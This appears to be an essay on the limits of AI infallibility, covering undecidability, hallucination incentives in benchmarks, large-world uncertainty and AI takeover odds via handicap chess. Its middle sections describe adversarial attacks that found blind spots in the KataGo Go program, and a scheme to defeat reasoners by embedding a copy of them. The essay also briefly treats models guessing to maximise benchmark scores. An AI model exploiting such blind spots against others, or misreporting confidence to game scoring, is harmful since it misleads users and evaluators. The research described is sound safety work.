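If someone is determined to do the opposite of whatever they hear predicted, no yes-or-no prediction announced to them can be correct. The AI could predict their behaviour accurately if it kept the prediction secret, but it might have trouble using the prediction without revealing it.

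A prediction about a financial market can change the market, because traders act on it. If traders see a reliable forecast that a share will rise from $100 to $120 next month, they will buy it today, and the price will rise today instead. AI Impacts calls markets "anti-inductive" because once people notice a pattern, they trade on it until it disappears. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic says AI forecasters are probably having a small effect on markets, since some of his customers use Mantic's forecasts when they trade. A single superintelligence in a market of human traders might still find patterns that nobody else could see. But if several such systems traded against one another, each would have to predict the others' trades, which would depend on what they expected it to do.

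## Do logic and computation rule out an AI that never errs?

In a lecture on 20 February 1947, Alan Turing spoke about infallible machines, and he was thinking of machines that answer mathematical questions. The lecture was about the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he had designed, but towards the end he took up an argument against machine intelligence. Logicians had proved that for certain systems of logic, no machine can sort every formula into provable and unprovable. According to the argument, a machine built for this job must sometimes give no answer, whereas a human mathematician can search for new methods of proof and ought eventually to succeed.

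Turing thought this comparison unfair. Engineers could let the machine give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer, and mathematicians also blunder when they try out new methods. In the text printed in *The Essential Turing* (2004), he concludes that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He adds that the theorems don't limit how intelligent a machine can be if it isn't expected to be infallible.

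Turing gave an example a year later. As a schoolboy, the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss supposedly added 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54 immediately, presumably by a shortcut such as multiplying the average, 34.5, by the 14 terms to get 483. Turing imagined giving him 23 + 34 + 45 + … + 199, where each number is 11 more than the last, except that the ninth is 112 instead of 111. Gauss might have used his shortcut and answered 1,887 instead of 1,888. Slower children who added the numbers one by one would probably have avoided that mistake. But a fast machine could use the shortcut and still check every term, so the example doesn't show that intelligence requires errors, and the case for that claim rests on the theorems.

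### A question the machine can't get right

A machine that must answer yes or no, however intelligent, will be wrong when asked, "Will you answer no to this question?" If it answers yes, it is wrong because it didn't answer no, and if it answers no, it is wrong because it did. It can avoid the error if it is allowed to stay silent. The correct answer is then no, but only someone other than the machine can say so without being wrong.

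This looks like a trick with words, but Turing had found the same trap in 1936 in a plain question about computer programs. Some programs eventually stop and others run for ever, and the *halting problem* is to tell which will do which. Suppose somebody claims that a program H always gives the right answer. A programmer can then write another program, D, that works like this:

1. D reads the text of any program P.
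2. D asks H whether P would stop if it were given its own text to read.
3. If H answers "stops", D repeats itself for ever. If H answers "runs for ever", D stops.

When D runs on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts, so H is wrong about D. The argument doesn't depend on how H works, so it also applies to a superintelligence that runs on a computer.

The proof shows that every program that always answers gets some halting question wrong. It doesn't produce a single question that every program gets wrong, since a different program might be right about D. A program that can say "don't know" need never be wrong. For example, it could run P for a million steps, say "stops" if P stops in that time, and say "don't know" otherwise.

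The halting problem also leads to a limit on proof. Consider axioms that prove only true statements, with proofs that a computer can check. If such axioms could prove, for every program that runs forever, that it never stops, a computer could solve the halting problem. It would run a program while searching through all possible proofs, until either the program stopped or a proof appeared that it never would. No computer can solve the halting problem, so some program must run forever without the axioms being able to prove that it does. Kurt Gödel had reached a similar conclusion by another route in 1931. His incompleteness theorem shows that every consistent set of axioms that a computer can list and that is strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor disprovable.

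### Accurate, trusted and human-level

*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, even if it is allowed to answer "don't know". The paper calls a system *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, *trusted* if people assume that it is accurate, and *human-level* if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

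In the simplest version of the proof, a program G queries the system about whether G always stops. If the system answers that G does, G runs for ever. If the system gives any other answer, including "don't know", G stops. An accurate system therefore can't answer that G stops, so G does stop. Anyone who trusts the system to be accurate can prove that G stops, but the system can't give that answer.

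The people have no special insight here. The system could follow the same reasoning, but if it announced the conclusion, G would run for ever and the conclusion would be false. People, or a second AI that trusted the first, could announce it without making it false because G doesn't consult them. Developers could also train a new version of the system to answer correctly about G, but that version would fail on a new G that consulted it. The people's proof also depends on their trust in the system, which may be hard to justify for a superintelligence whose workings nobody fully understands.

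A time limit doesn't remove the problem. For any number of steps *T*, there is a program that people who trust the system can quickly prove won't stop within *T* steps, but the system must answer "don't know" unless it runs for nearly *T* steps itself. If *T* is a billion billion and the system does a billion steps a second, running that long would take about 32 years. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system whose stated probabilities need only be within 25 percentage points of the truth. If that system always finishes its work, there is still a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%, but about which the system must decline to answer.

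This definition, though, places a system below human level if it misses a single problem, so an AI that cured every disease and failed only on G would not qualify.

### The same problem in different words

In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) find a similar limit in much more ordinary questions. They call an AI a consistent reasoner if it answers a problem correctly however the problem is worded. They argue that any AI that always answers and tries to reason consistently will give infinitely many wrong answers to problems in basic arithmetic.

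In one of their examples, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments that deliver *a*₁ and *a*₂ per second. To keep the total time as short as possible, the patient should get only the faster treatment. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, that means two seconds of the second treatment and none of the first. If the rates are equal, any split takes the same time.

The trouble arises because Bastounis and colleagues, following Turing, let a question describe a number by a program that prints closer and closer approximations to it. Suppose *a*₁ is 1/2 and the program for *a*₂ keeps printing 0.5. The two rates may be equal, or they may differ in the billionth decimal place. An AI that has to answer must eventually stop checking. An opponent can exploit this by putting a copy of the AI inside the program for *a*₂. The program prints 0.5 while the copy works on the question. Once the copy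 has an answer, the program moves *a*₂ slightly up or down so that the answer is wrong.

Unlike the halting problem, these problems are all solvable if each comes in only one wording. An AI could then memorise the one sentence that describes equal rates and, for every other sentence, read approximations of the rates until they differed. An AI fails only because it accepts every wording and always answers.

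The mistake may also hardly matter. If *a*₂ exceeds 1/2 by a billionth and the AI picks the first treatment, the patient is treated for about four billionths of a second too long. The questions can also be very long. Bastounis and colleagues show how to write a trillion of them, each at most about 3,300 characters longer than the AI's code. They argue that a human-level AI can't refuse long questions, since a person could scroll to the end of a string of zeros ending in 1, however long, and find the last digit. But people can't necessarily answer the long questions that defeat the AI. Bastounis and colleagues add that only the part of the code that handles basic arithmetic matters, and that an AI will also fail on some shorter questions.

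Their remedy is an AI with a time limit. It returns either a correct answer with a proof or "I don't know". Given enough time, it solves every problem in the collection except the one with equal rates, which it always declines to answer. But it can't work out beforehand how much time is enough, so at some point it has to give up.

### Two machines that predict each other

David Wolpert, a researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, found a limit that doesn't depend on computers. In *Physical limits of inference* (2007), he treats observing, predicting and remembering as the same kind of process, in which someone sets up a device with a question and the device later gives an answer.

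Suppose two machines must simultaneously answer yes or no. Machine A is asked, "Will B answer yes?" and machine B is asked, "Will A answer no?" A is right only if the two answers match, and B is right only if they differ, so at least one machine is wrong. The general theorem applies to any two devices whose questions can be chosen independently. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, stresses that such results need no assumptions about the laws of physics. They would hold in a finite universe without chaos, even if the devices could send signals faster than light or compute things that no computer can.

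So no universe could contain two of Laplace's all-knowing intellects that could always predict each other's answers. But the theorem allows a superintelligence to predict everything that people say, as long as they can't predict everything it says.

### How much do the theorems matter?

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows that human minds surpass machines, because people can see the truth of statements that a machine can't prove. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed the argument. The usual reply is that people can see this only if they know that the machine's axioms are consistent, and they can't be certain that even their own reasoning is consistent. In 1962 C. H. Whiteley answered Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so it is true, and everyone else can assert it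 consistently.

The theorems concern worst cases, and other cases can often be solved. In 2006 Byron Cook and colleagues at Microsoft described a tool that could prove that some real programs, such as printer drivers, always finish their work. In 2024 an online group of amateurs and professionals finished working out which of Turing's idealised machines with five internal states eventually stop. There are 16.7 trillion of these machines, and the longest-running one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. But mathematicians have built a machine with 748 states that runs for ever if the standard axioms of mathematics are consistent, and nobody can prove from those axioms that it does.

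An AI could therefore fail on some contrived questions and still be right about everything people care about, including how to cure cancer. But the contrived questions could matter in practice if developers asked an AI to check programs that contain the AI itself. Panigrahy and Sharan extend their theorem to the question of whether a program will ever do something harmful, and suggest that such self-referential cases may not be far-fetched for a general-purpose system.

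### Answers that take too long to compute

Other answers follow from known facts but would take too long to work out. For example, the rules of chess determine whether White can force a win, but nobody has been able to compute the answer. A map of 60 cities determines the shortest tour through all of them, but there are about 7 × 10⁷⁹ possible tours, far too many to check one by one.

Clever methods avoid checking most of the tours. For a puzzle with 1.9 million towns and cities around the world, the computer scientist Keld Helsgaun found a tour that is at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible. A delivery company would hardly notice the difference, but by the strict standard of infallibility, any tour longer than the shortest is a wrong answer.

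Approximation doesn't always work so well. Suppose you have a list of conditions, each of which gives positions for three switches and is met if at least one of those switches is in its given position. Setting the switches at random meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. In 1997 Johan Håstad proved that guaranteeing any larger fraction is as hard as solving the problem exactly, even for lists where some setting meets every condition. With encryption, an approximate answer may be useless, since a key with one wrong digit won't decode the message.

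Most of this hardness is unproven, though computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for the worst cases of problems like these. Many also assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which the time needed for the worst switch problems grows exponentially with the number of switches. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced candidate refutations of it. Even a correct refutation might not make the problems practical to solve. A method that took 2^√*n* steps for *n* switches would refute the hypothesis but still need about 10³⁰ steps for 10,000 switches.

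### Learning to say "I don't know"

Today's language models make many errors that have nothing to do with these theorems. In May 2025 Adam Kalai and fellow researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes such plausible falsehoods, or *hallucinations*, to the way developers train and test models.

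Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a pretrained model produces errors at least about twice as often as it would misjudge whether a statement was valid. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't learned, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong for each person. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

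This doesn't hold for all language models. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, but it imitates its training text very poorly. Kalai and Santosh Vempala had already noted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that later training reduces hallucinations but makes models somewhat less calibrated.

Hallucinations persist after this later training, according to Kalai and colleagues, because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining to answer. If tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 1.8 points on average, and guessing would raise the average score only when the chance of being right was above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising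 models for declining, because adding a few special tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place.

OpenAI gave an example when it publicised the paper. On a test of factual questions, its older model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 got 22% right and 26% wrong, because it declined to answer about half the time. A ranking by right answers alone would put o4-mini first.

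In January 2026 the company Artificial Analysis added a test that penalises wrong answers to its widely used ranking of AI models. The test deducts as much for a wrong answer as it awards for a right one, and deducts nothing for declining to answer. By the company's figures, of the questions that Google's Gemini 3 Pro didn't get right, it answered 88% wrongly instead of declining. The figure was 50% for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was released that February and got about as many questions right. But under this scoring, a model that is 51% sure of an answer still scores better on average by giving it. A developer who wanted no errors would have to make the penalty enormous, and the model would then decline almost everything it couldn't prove.

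### What a checked proof guarantees

In mathematics, an AI can prove a great deal. If it published only theorems that Lean had accepted, its answers would be very nearly infallible. The paradox of Bastounis and colleagues would not make it err, because it would give no answer when it had no proof.

We still have to trust that Lean's core program and the computer running it work correctly, that the axioms are consistent, and that the formal statement expresses what people meant to ask. A proof checker can't establish the axioms' consistency by itself, because Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

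A proof about a machine also assumes that the machine has been described correctly. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates human-written code into instructions for a processor, and its developers used a proof checker to show that the translation preserves the code's meaning. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported testing it and ten other compilers with millions of random programs. They found more than 325 errors. A few were in CompCert, but none were in the part that the proof covered. One of CompCert's errors came from an incomplete description of the processor, which no proof checker could have caught because the missing fact was about the chip.

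## Could it prepare for every contingency?

A superintelligent AI could not prepare for everything by listing every situation that could arise and deciding beforehand what to do in each, because the list would be far too long. If a situation depends on 100 yes-or-no factors, such as whether it is raining or whether a bridge is open, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible situations, or about 10³⁰. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would take about 40,000 years to check them all. A computer a thousand times as fast could cover only ten more factors in the same time, because each extra factor doubles the list.

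Any agent therefore has to generalise by treating a new situation like others it can already handle. This works well when the factors have little effect on one another. If rain calls for an umbrella and a closed bridge calls for a different route, two rules cover all four combinations. Software testers similarly check small combinations of settings instead of every possible configuration. Ten well-chosen tests can cover every pair of settings among 100 on-off switches. Richard Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology reported in 2004 that none of the software failures they had studied needed more than six conditions to coincide. But testers can use this method only if they know what the switches are.

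### Small worlds and large ones

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage describes a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook has three options:

| | The sixth egg is good | The sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelette | No omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
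| Throw it away | Five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelette |

Savage called a simplified picture like this a *small world*. The table lists everything that matters to the decision, so the cook can give each outcome a probability and a value and choose the best option. In a real kitchen, a guest might also be allergic to eggs, or the gas might run out. Savage thought nobody could plan even a picnic by considering every possibility. He had no general rules for choosing a good small world, and suspected it took judgement and experience.

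Later writers call a situation a *large world* when nobody can list its possibilities in advance. A superintelligence could work with much bigger tables than a person can, but it might lack the concepts to describe some of the possibilities. Doctors began using X-rays in 1896. A careful doctor that year could have listed electric shocks and broken glass among the dangers, and would soon have added burns, but he could not have listed genetic mutations. Biologists did not yet have the word "gene", and nobody showed that X-rays cause mutations until 1927.

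The doctor could still have added "something I haven't thought of" to his list and given it a probability. That might have persuaded him to use X-rays sparingly, which would have helped, but he would not have known which organs to shield. Solomonoff's ideal predictor avoids this problem because it starts with every computable world on its list, but no real machine can do that.

### Proving that failures are rare

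Even if a system generalised extremely well, its owners would have trouble proving it. Suppose it has done *n* tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ e^(−*pn*).

If a system has a small failure rate *p* and its failures are independent, its chance of completing *n* tasks without failing is about e^(−*pn*). This chance drops to 5% when *pn* = ln 20, or about 3. So if a system completes *n* tasks without failing, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

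To show that the system fails less than once in a million tasks, its owners would need three million tasks in a row without a failure. If one task failed, they would need about 4.7 million tasks in total. A million copies of an AI could do that many short tasks in an afternoon, but some tests take much longer. Aviation regulators want an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this in the air would take 10,000 aircraft flying nonstop for 34 years. Engineers instead analyse the design, test the parts and add backups.

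The rule also assumes that failures are independent and that future tasks will resemble the tested ones. Three million tasks completed without failure in peacetime would be weak evidence about how the system would perform in a war.

A superintelligence couldn't get around this by examining itself. It might find faults its developers had missed, and it could rule out some failures with a proof, provided the proof described the machine and its surroundings correctly. For everything else, it would have to judge its reliability from its record, as people would. If it gave some answers with 99.9999% confidence, it would need to compare about three million of them with the truth to check that it was right that often.

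An AI can also misjudge what it knows when the questions are unfamiliar. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to estimate whether they knew the answer to a question. The estimates were fairly good on the kinds of question used in training, but less well calibrated on new kinds. Those models were much weaker than today's, but a game-playing program far better than any human has since shown the same problem more dramatically.

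### A blind spot in a superhuman player

KataGo is a program that plays Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones. It learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program then searches through possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker practised against a copy of KataGo that was no longer learning, and it could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position.

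The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. This worked only when KataGo did little or no searching. Wang and colleagues then blocked the trick and trained a new attacker, which found a different weakness. KataGo would build a large ring of stones, misjudge how safe it was, and lose all of it at once.

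The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo searched about 4,000 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best human players. With ten million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Yet amateurs can beat the attacker, because it isn't very good at Go in general. Training it took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

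One member of the team, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to win the same way. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

KataGo's estimated chance of winning these games usually stayed above 99% until shortly before it lost, often until one move before the capture. Its estimates were much better in games against itself, so anyone who checked its calibration on ordinary games would have found little wrong. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before.

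David Wu, who created KataGo, offers a partial explanation in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A rule of thumb for telling whether a group of stones is safe works for ordinary groups but fails for a group that loops back on itself. Such loops are rare in KataGo's training games, so the network applies to them what it learned from ordinary groups. Human beginners can make the same mistake, but they usually understand it soon after someone explains it.

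### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that searched only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of its games against the same network when that network searched about 4,000 positions per move.

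Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was KataGo's own, with more training and more examples. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The third was a different kind of neural network. KataGo's original network combines information from neighbouring points, and some people suspected that this made it bad at judging large rings. The researchers therefore trained a Go program on a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. New attackers beat all three, even when the defenders searched 65,536 positions per move:

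| Defence | Share of games the attacker won |
|---|---|
| Practice on hand-made examples | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| A different kind of network | 78% |

The third result suggests that the usual network design is not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect the training method. A program that plays only against itself may never meet an opponent who tests what it has misunderstood.

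They also found an unrelated weakness in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating earlier positions. The rule rarely matters in ordinary games. An attacker exploiting this weakness won 91% of its games against KataGo's December 2023 network when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but did much worse when KataGo searched more.

The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker beat the program from the nine rounds in 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but in 4% when it examined 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports a similar decline for another attack on the December 2023 network, which won 65% of games at 4,096 positions and 27% at 65,536. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing. In the nine rounds,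 finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so faster ways of finding attacks might eventually produce a secure player.

Ju, Wu and colleagues had more success with a network that mixes the two designs (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, 2025). On 24 recorded games supplied by Wang's team, it reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But nobody trained a new attacker against this network, and the earlier defences had also looked good until new attackers were trained against them.

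In the interview, published in March 2026, Wu says KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of ring positions correctly but the underlying problem is "still unsolved". He describes the difficulty as a combinatorial explosion. When groups of stones race to capture each other, the result can depend on how many groups are involved, the free points around each one, which of those points they share, and the size and shape of the spaces inside them. Developers can add examples until KataGo gets most combinations right, but it will still get some wrong.

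A general system would have some defences that KataGo lacks. KataGo doesn't learn from a loss while it is playing, and nobody can explain the mistake to it in words. An AI that could read this research might avoid the ring trick immediately. But somebody would have to discover each blind spot first, and an attacker with a copy of the AI could practise against it in private until they found one. KataGo is good evidence that great skill doesn't automatically remove blind spots, but weak evidence that no system could find and repair its own.

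### Strange mistakes by capable systems

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) warn against the kind of inference that would lead us to conclude that KataGo doesn't really understand Go. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. They argue that because there are enormously many goals and environments, any way of combining a system's performance in all of them into a single score would be arbitrary. AI is likely to be a "strange intelligence", with superhuman abilities alongside errors that few people would make.

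They mainly compare such errors to optical illusions. People reliably see two equal lines as unequal when the arrowheads at their ends point different ways, but nobody takes this as proof that people lack general intelligence. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle may likewise have a blind spot in an otherwise impressive ability. Sometimes the classifier is responding consistently to patterns in the image that people can't see.

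The Go results support Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view that intelligence isn't a single scale. KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker, so even within one game the players can't be ranked by strength. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say only that odd errors *on their own* don't disprove high ability. A system that failed at most ordinary tasks would still be unintelligent by their definition.

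The same argument counts against infallibility. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at seemingly obvious tasks, and they note that no finite agent could achieve every goal in every environment. They also warn against assuming that a system that excels on one kind of test will do well on another. They think people will probably keep some advantages as long as human minds work differently from AI. A system could be both superintelligent and strange if it had a few such weaknesses but still outperformed people at *virtually* all tasks.

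### Reliability over long tasks

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In May 2026 METR put the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but its 80% time horizon at only about three hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, so the gap between the two horizons may be wider.

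We would expect a gap like this if a task can go wrong at any point. If the risk of a fatal error is the same in every hour of work and the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, the chance of completing a task of *t* hours is 0.5^(*t*/16). That is 80% for a task of about five hours and 99% for one of 14 minutes. METR's 80% horizon of about three hours is shorter than this simple model predicts.

The same arithmetic applies to the steps of a plan. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of success and one failure ruins the plan, the plan succeeds 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. For the plan to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to work 99.99% of the time. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that language models were doomed because their errors would accumulate like this with every word.

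LeCun's argument is weak because it assumes that one error ruins the whole plan. If the agent detects and repairs nine out of ten errors, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and the 100-step plan succeeds about 90% of the time. Today's models could hardly complete tasks that take people many hours if they never repaired their mistakes. But an agent can only repair errors it detects in time, and KataGo usually detected them too late.

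Trying again helps only if the attempts don't all fail for the same reason. An 80% average success rate on three-hour tasks doesn't show whether a model fails at random one time in five or always fails the same fifth of the tasks.

### When the backup fails too

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had prepared its driverless taxis to treat a dark junction as one where every driver must stop and take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request for a person at a remote centre to confirm its assessment of the situation.

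Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. It had foreseen that a traffic light might go dark and had provided a sensible backup, which was for cars to ask for confirmation, but the backup could not cope with thousands of requests at once. The requests piled up, and some cars stood waiting in the road and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service. It then began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross with less hesitation.

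### Doing without foresight

It is possible to prepare for events without foreseeing them. A thermostat keeps a room warm whether somebody has opened a window or the weather has changed, because it responds to the temperature, whatever the cause. Savage's cook, without knowing whether the sixth egg is rotten, can break it into a saucer, which keeps the other five eggs safe and adds only a little washing-up.

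One flight in 1982 shows how much such precautions can achieve. A British Airways jumbo jet flew into volcanic ash at night near Java, and all four engines stopped. The crew did not know about the ash, which weather radar doesn't show. But the plane was high enough to glide for more than ten minutes, which gave them a safety margin, and they could keep trying to restart the engines because a failed attempt did no further harm. They succeeded once the plane had sunk out of the ash, and it landed safely in Jakarta.

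A superintelligence could use all these methods, and would probably use them better than people do. It could watch more instruments, react faster and rehearse more emergencies, so an unexpected event would not necessarily leave it helpless. But the methods have limits. One is that backups can all fail from the same cause. An aircraft carries several engines so that it can keep flying if one fails, but the ash affected all of the jumbo jet's engines.

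Suppose each of two backup systems fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail once in a million uses. But if just 1% of failures have a cause that disables both systems, both fail about 11 times in a million. Copies of the same AI would share all its blind spots, so a second copy might approve the first one's mistake. Even separately built systems can share a weakness. People have used the ring trick to beat several other leading Go programs, so a majority vote among those programs might well have chosen the losing move.

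Safety margins protect only against the dangers that engineers have in mind. The designers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had allowed for the steady push of winds much stronger than the one that destroyed it in 1940, but not for the way a moderate wind could make the deck twist further and further until it broke. A bridge built to withstand every imaginable force would have cost far more and might not have been worth building.

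Feedback helps only if it arrives in time to act on it. People added lead to petrol from the 1920s, and it took decades to establish how much the fumes harmed children. An agent that changed the climate or released a new organism might also see the consequences too late to correct them, and some actions can't be corrected at all.

Opponents make all of this harder, because they look for conditions in which the precautions fail. KataGo's search provides a kind of feedback by playing out possible moves to check the network's initial evaluation. An ordinary player would hardly ever have reached a position where both the evaluation and the check were wrong, but the program that Wang and colleagues trained to look for such positions reached one in almost every game.

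## Does greater intelligence mean winning?

An AI could make mistakes, be taken by surprise and still beat every human opponent. To be invincible, it would have to be certain of winning, which depends on the contest as well as the player. A superintelligence could do no better than anyone else at calling a fair coin toss, but people have almost no chance against a good chess program.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee gave the ratings in late 2023, in Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, had 3545 points, and Magnus Carlsen, the strongest human, had 2839. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, a player rated *D* points below an opponent can expect to score, per game,

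1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

For a gap of 706 points, the expected score is 1.7%. In 100 games, Carlsen could expect three or four draws and no wins. The figure is rough because engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* puts the best engines above 3600 and Carlsen's peak at 2882, which lowers the expected score to about 1.6%.

### Chess with pieces missing

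Those ratings assume that both players start with the same pieces. An AI in conflict with humanity would probably start with far fewer resources, since people own the factories, the power stations and the armies. Handicap chess gives some idea of how far skill can make up for this. Volunteers who work on the chess program Leela Chess Zero have built versions that start without a knight, a rook or even the queen, and strong players have taken them on:

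| Leela gives up | Opponent | Human's starting time | Score (Leela–human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara, March 2024 | mostly 3 minutes | 3–7 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang, December 2024 | mostly 3 minutes | 9.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 minutes | 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, January 2025 | 3 minutes | 8.5–0.5 |
| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | 3 minutes | 14–2 |
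| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura, 2025 | 3 minutes | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2166, November 2025 | 90 minutes | 22–9 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | 3 minutes | 14–20 |

The named opponents are all grandmasters, and Caruana was number two in the world. Players also gained between 1 and 30 seconds with each move.

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, but Navara won easily and Liang lost. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) attributes the difference to Leela's training. Navara faced an ordinary Leela network, while Liang faced one trained specially to play with a piece missing. A player who is behind needs different habits. Grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who helps run the project, explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that the side with fewer pieces should avoid even exchanges, because eight against nine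 is a better ratio for it than four against five. Navara, who was ahead, did the opposite. Sadler lists the rules Navara set himself, which included exchanging queens when possible and keeping the position simple.

Time made an even bigger difference. Benjamin, rated about 200 points below Navara, won narrowly with an hour on his clock, while Leela spent only a second or so on each move. Caruana, with three minutes, scored half a point in nine games, according to Kaufman's posts in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025). Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that, for people who start a rook ahead, playing with 90 minutes instead of three is worth about 600 rating points. By the rating formula, a gap that size turns an even match into one in which the weaker side scores 3%. It also estimates that, with 90 minutes, a player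 rated about 2600 should break even when Leela starts without a knight, and one rated about 2400 when it starts without a rook.

Even when Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight, most masters lost to it overall in fast games. Grandmasters and international masters played more than 400 games at the time limit at which Xiong won, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that only he came out ahead. People who beat the program took more than 70 moves on average.

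These are the project's own reports, and several of the matches were short and informal. But the scores are lopsided enough to show that skill can make up for a lot of missing material, especially when the opponent has little time to think. Still, a player with only a king left cannot checkmate, however intelligent that player is. Avoiding defeat is also easier than winning. An amateur who posted his games under Kaufman's report started a rook ahead, locked the pawns together and shuffled his king back and forth. He lost nine of the 14 games and drew the other five. In a real conflict, a stand-off might be all people need.

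Nobody knows how large a disadvantage in resources an AI could overcome through greater intelligence outside chess. In other contests, the players can also change the rules or refuse to play.

### Why the world may be different

Lee thinks chess has misled people about superintelligence. Both players see the whole board and every move has a known result, so a program can keep improving by computing more. Most important work depends instead on knowledge, which people often get only by trying things. Thomas Edison tested 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb, and generals find out in battle which of their assumptions were wrong.

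Knowledge also doesn't transfer between tasks as computing power does. Knowing a lot about French literature, for example, won't help anyone design a rocket. Separate organisations hold much knowledge in private databases and in their members' heads, and armies are unlikely to share theirs with a hostile AI. Lee therefore expects many AIs with different strengths, none of which could take over the world.

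Later progress has contradicted part of this argument. Lee suspected that on many tasks AI would level off near the human level, much as a student who has learned physics from 20 textbooks gains little from another 180. In mathematics, AI has since gone beyond what the textbooks contain. Single models also now work in mathematics, programming and biology, so combining different kinds of knowledge in one system has proved easier than he expected. His point about private knowledge still holds, since no system can learn from records it can't obtain.

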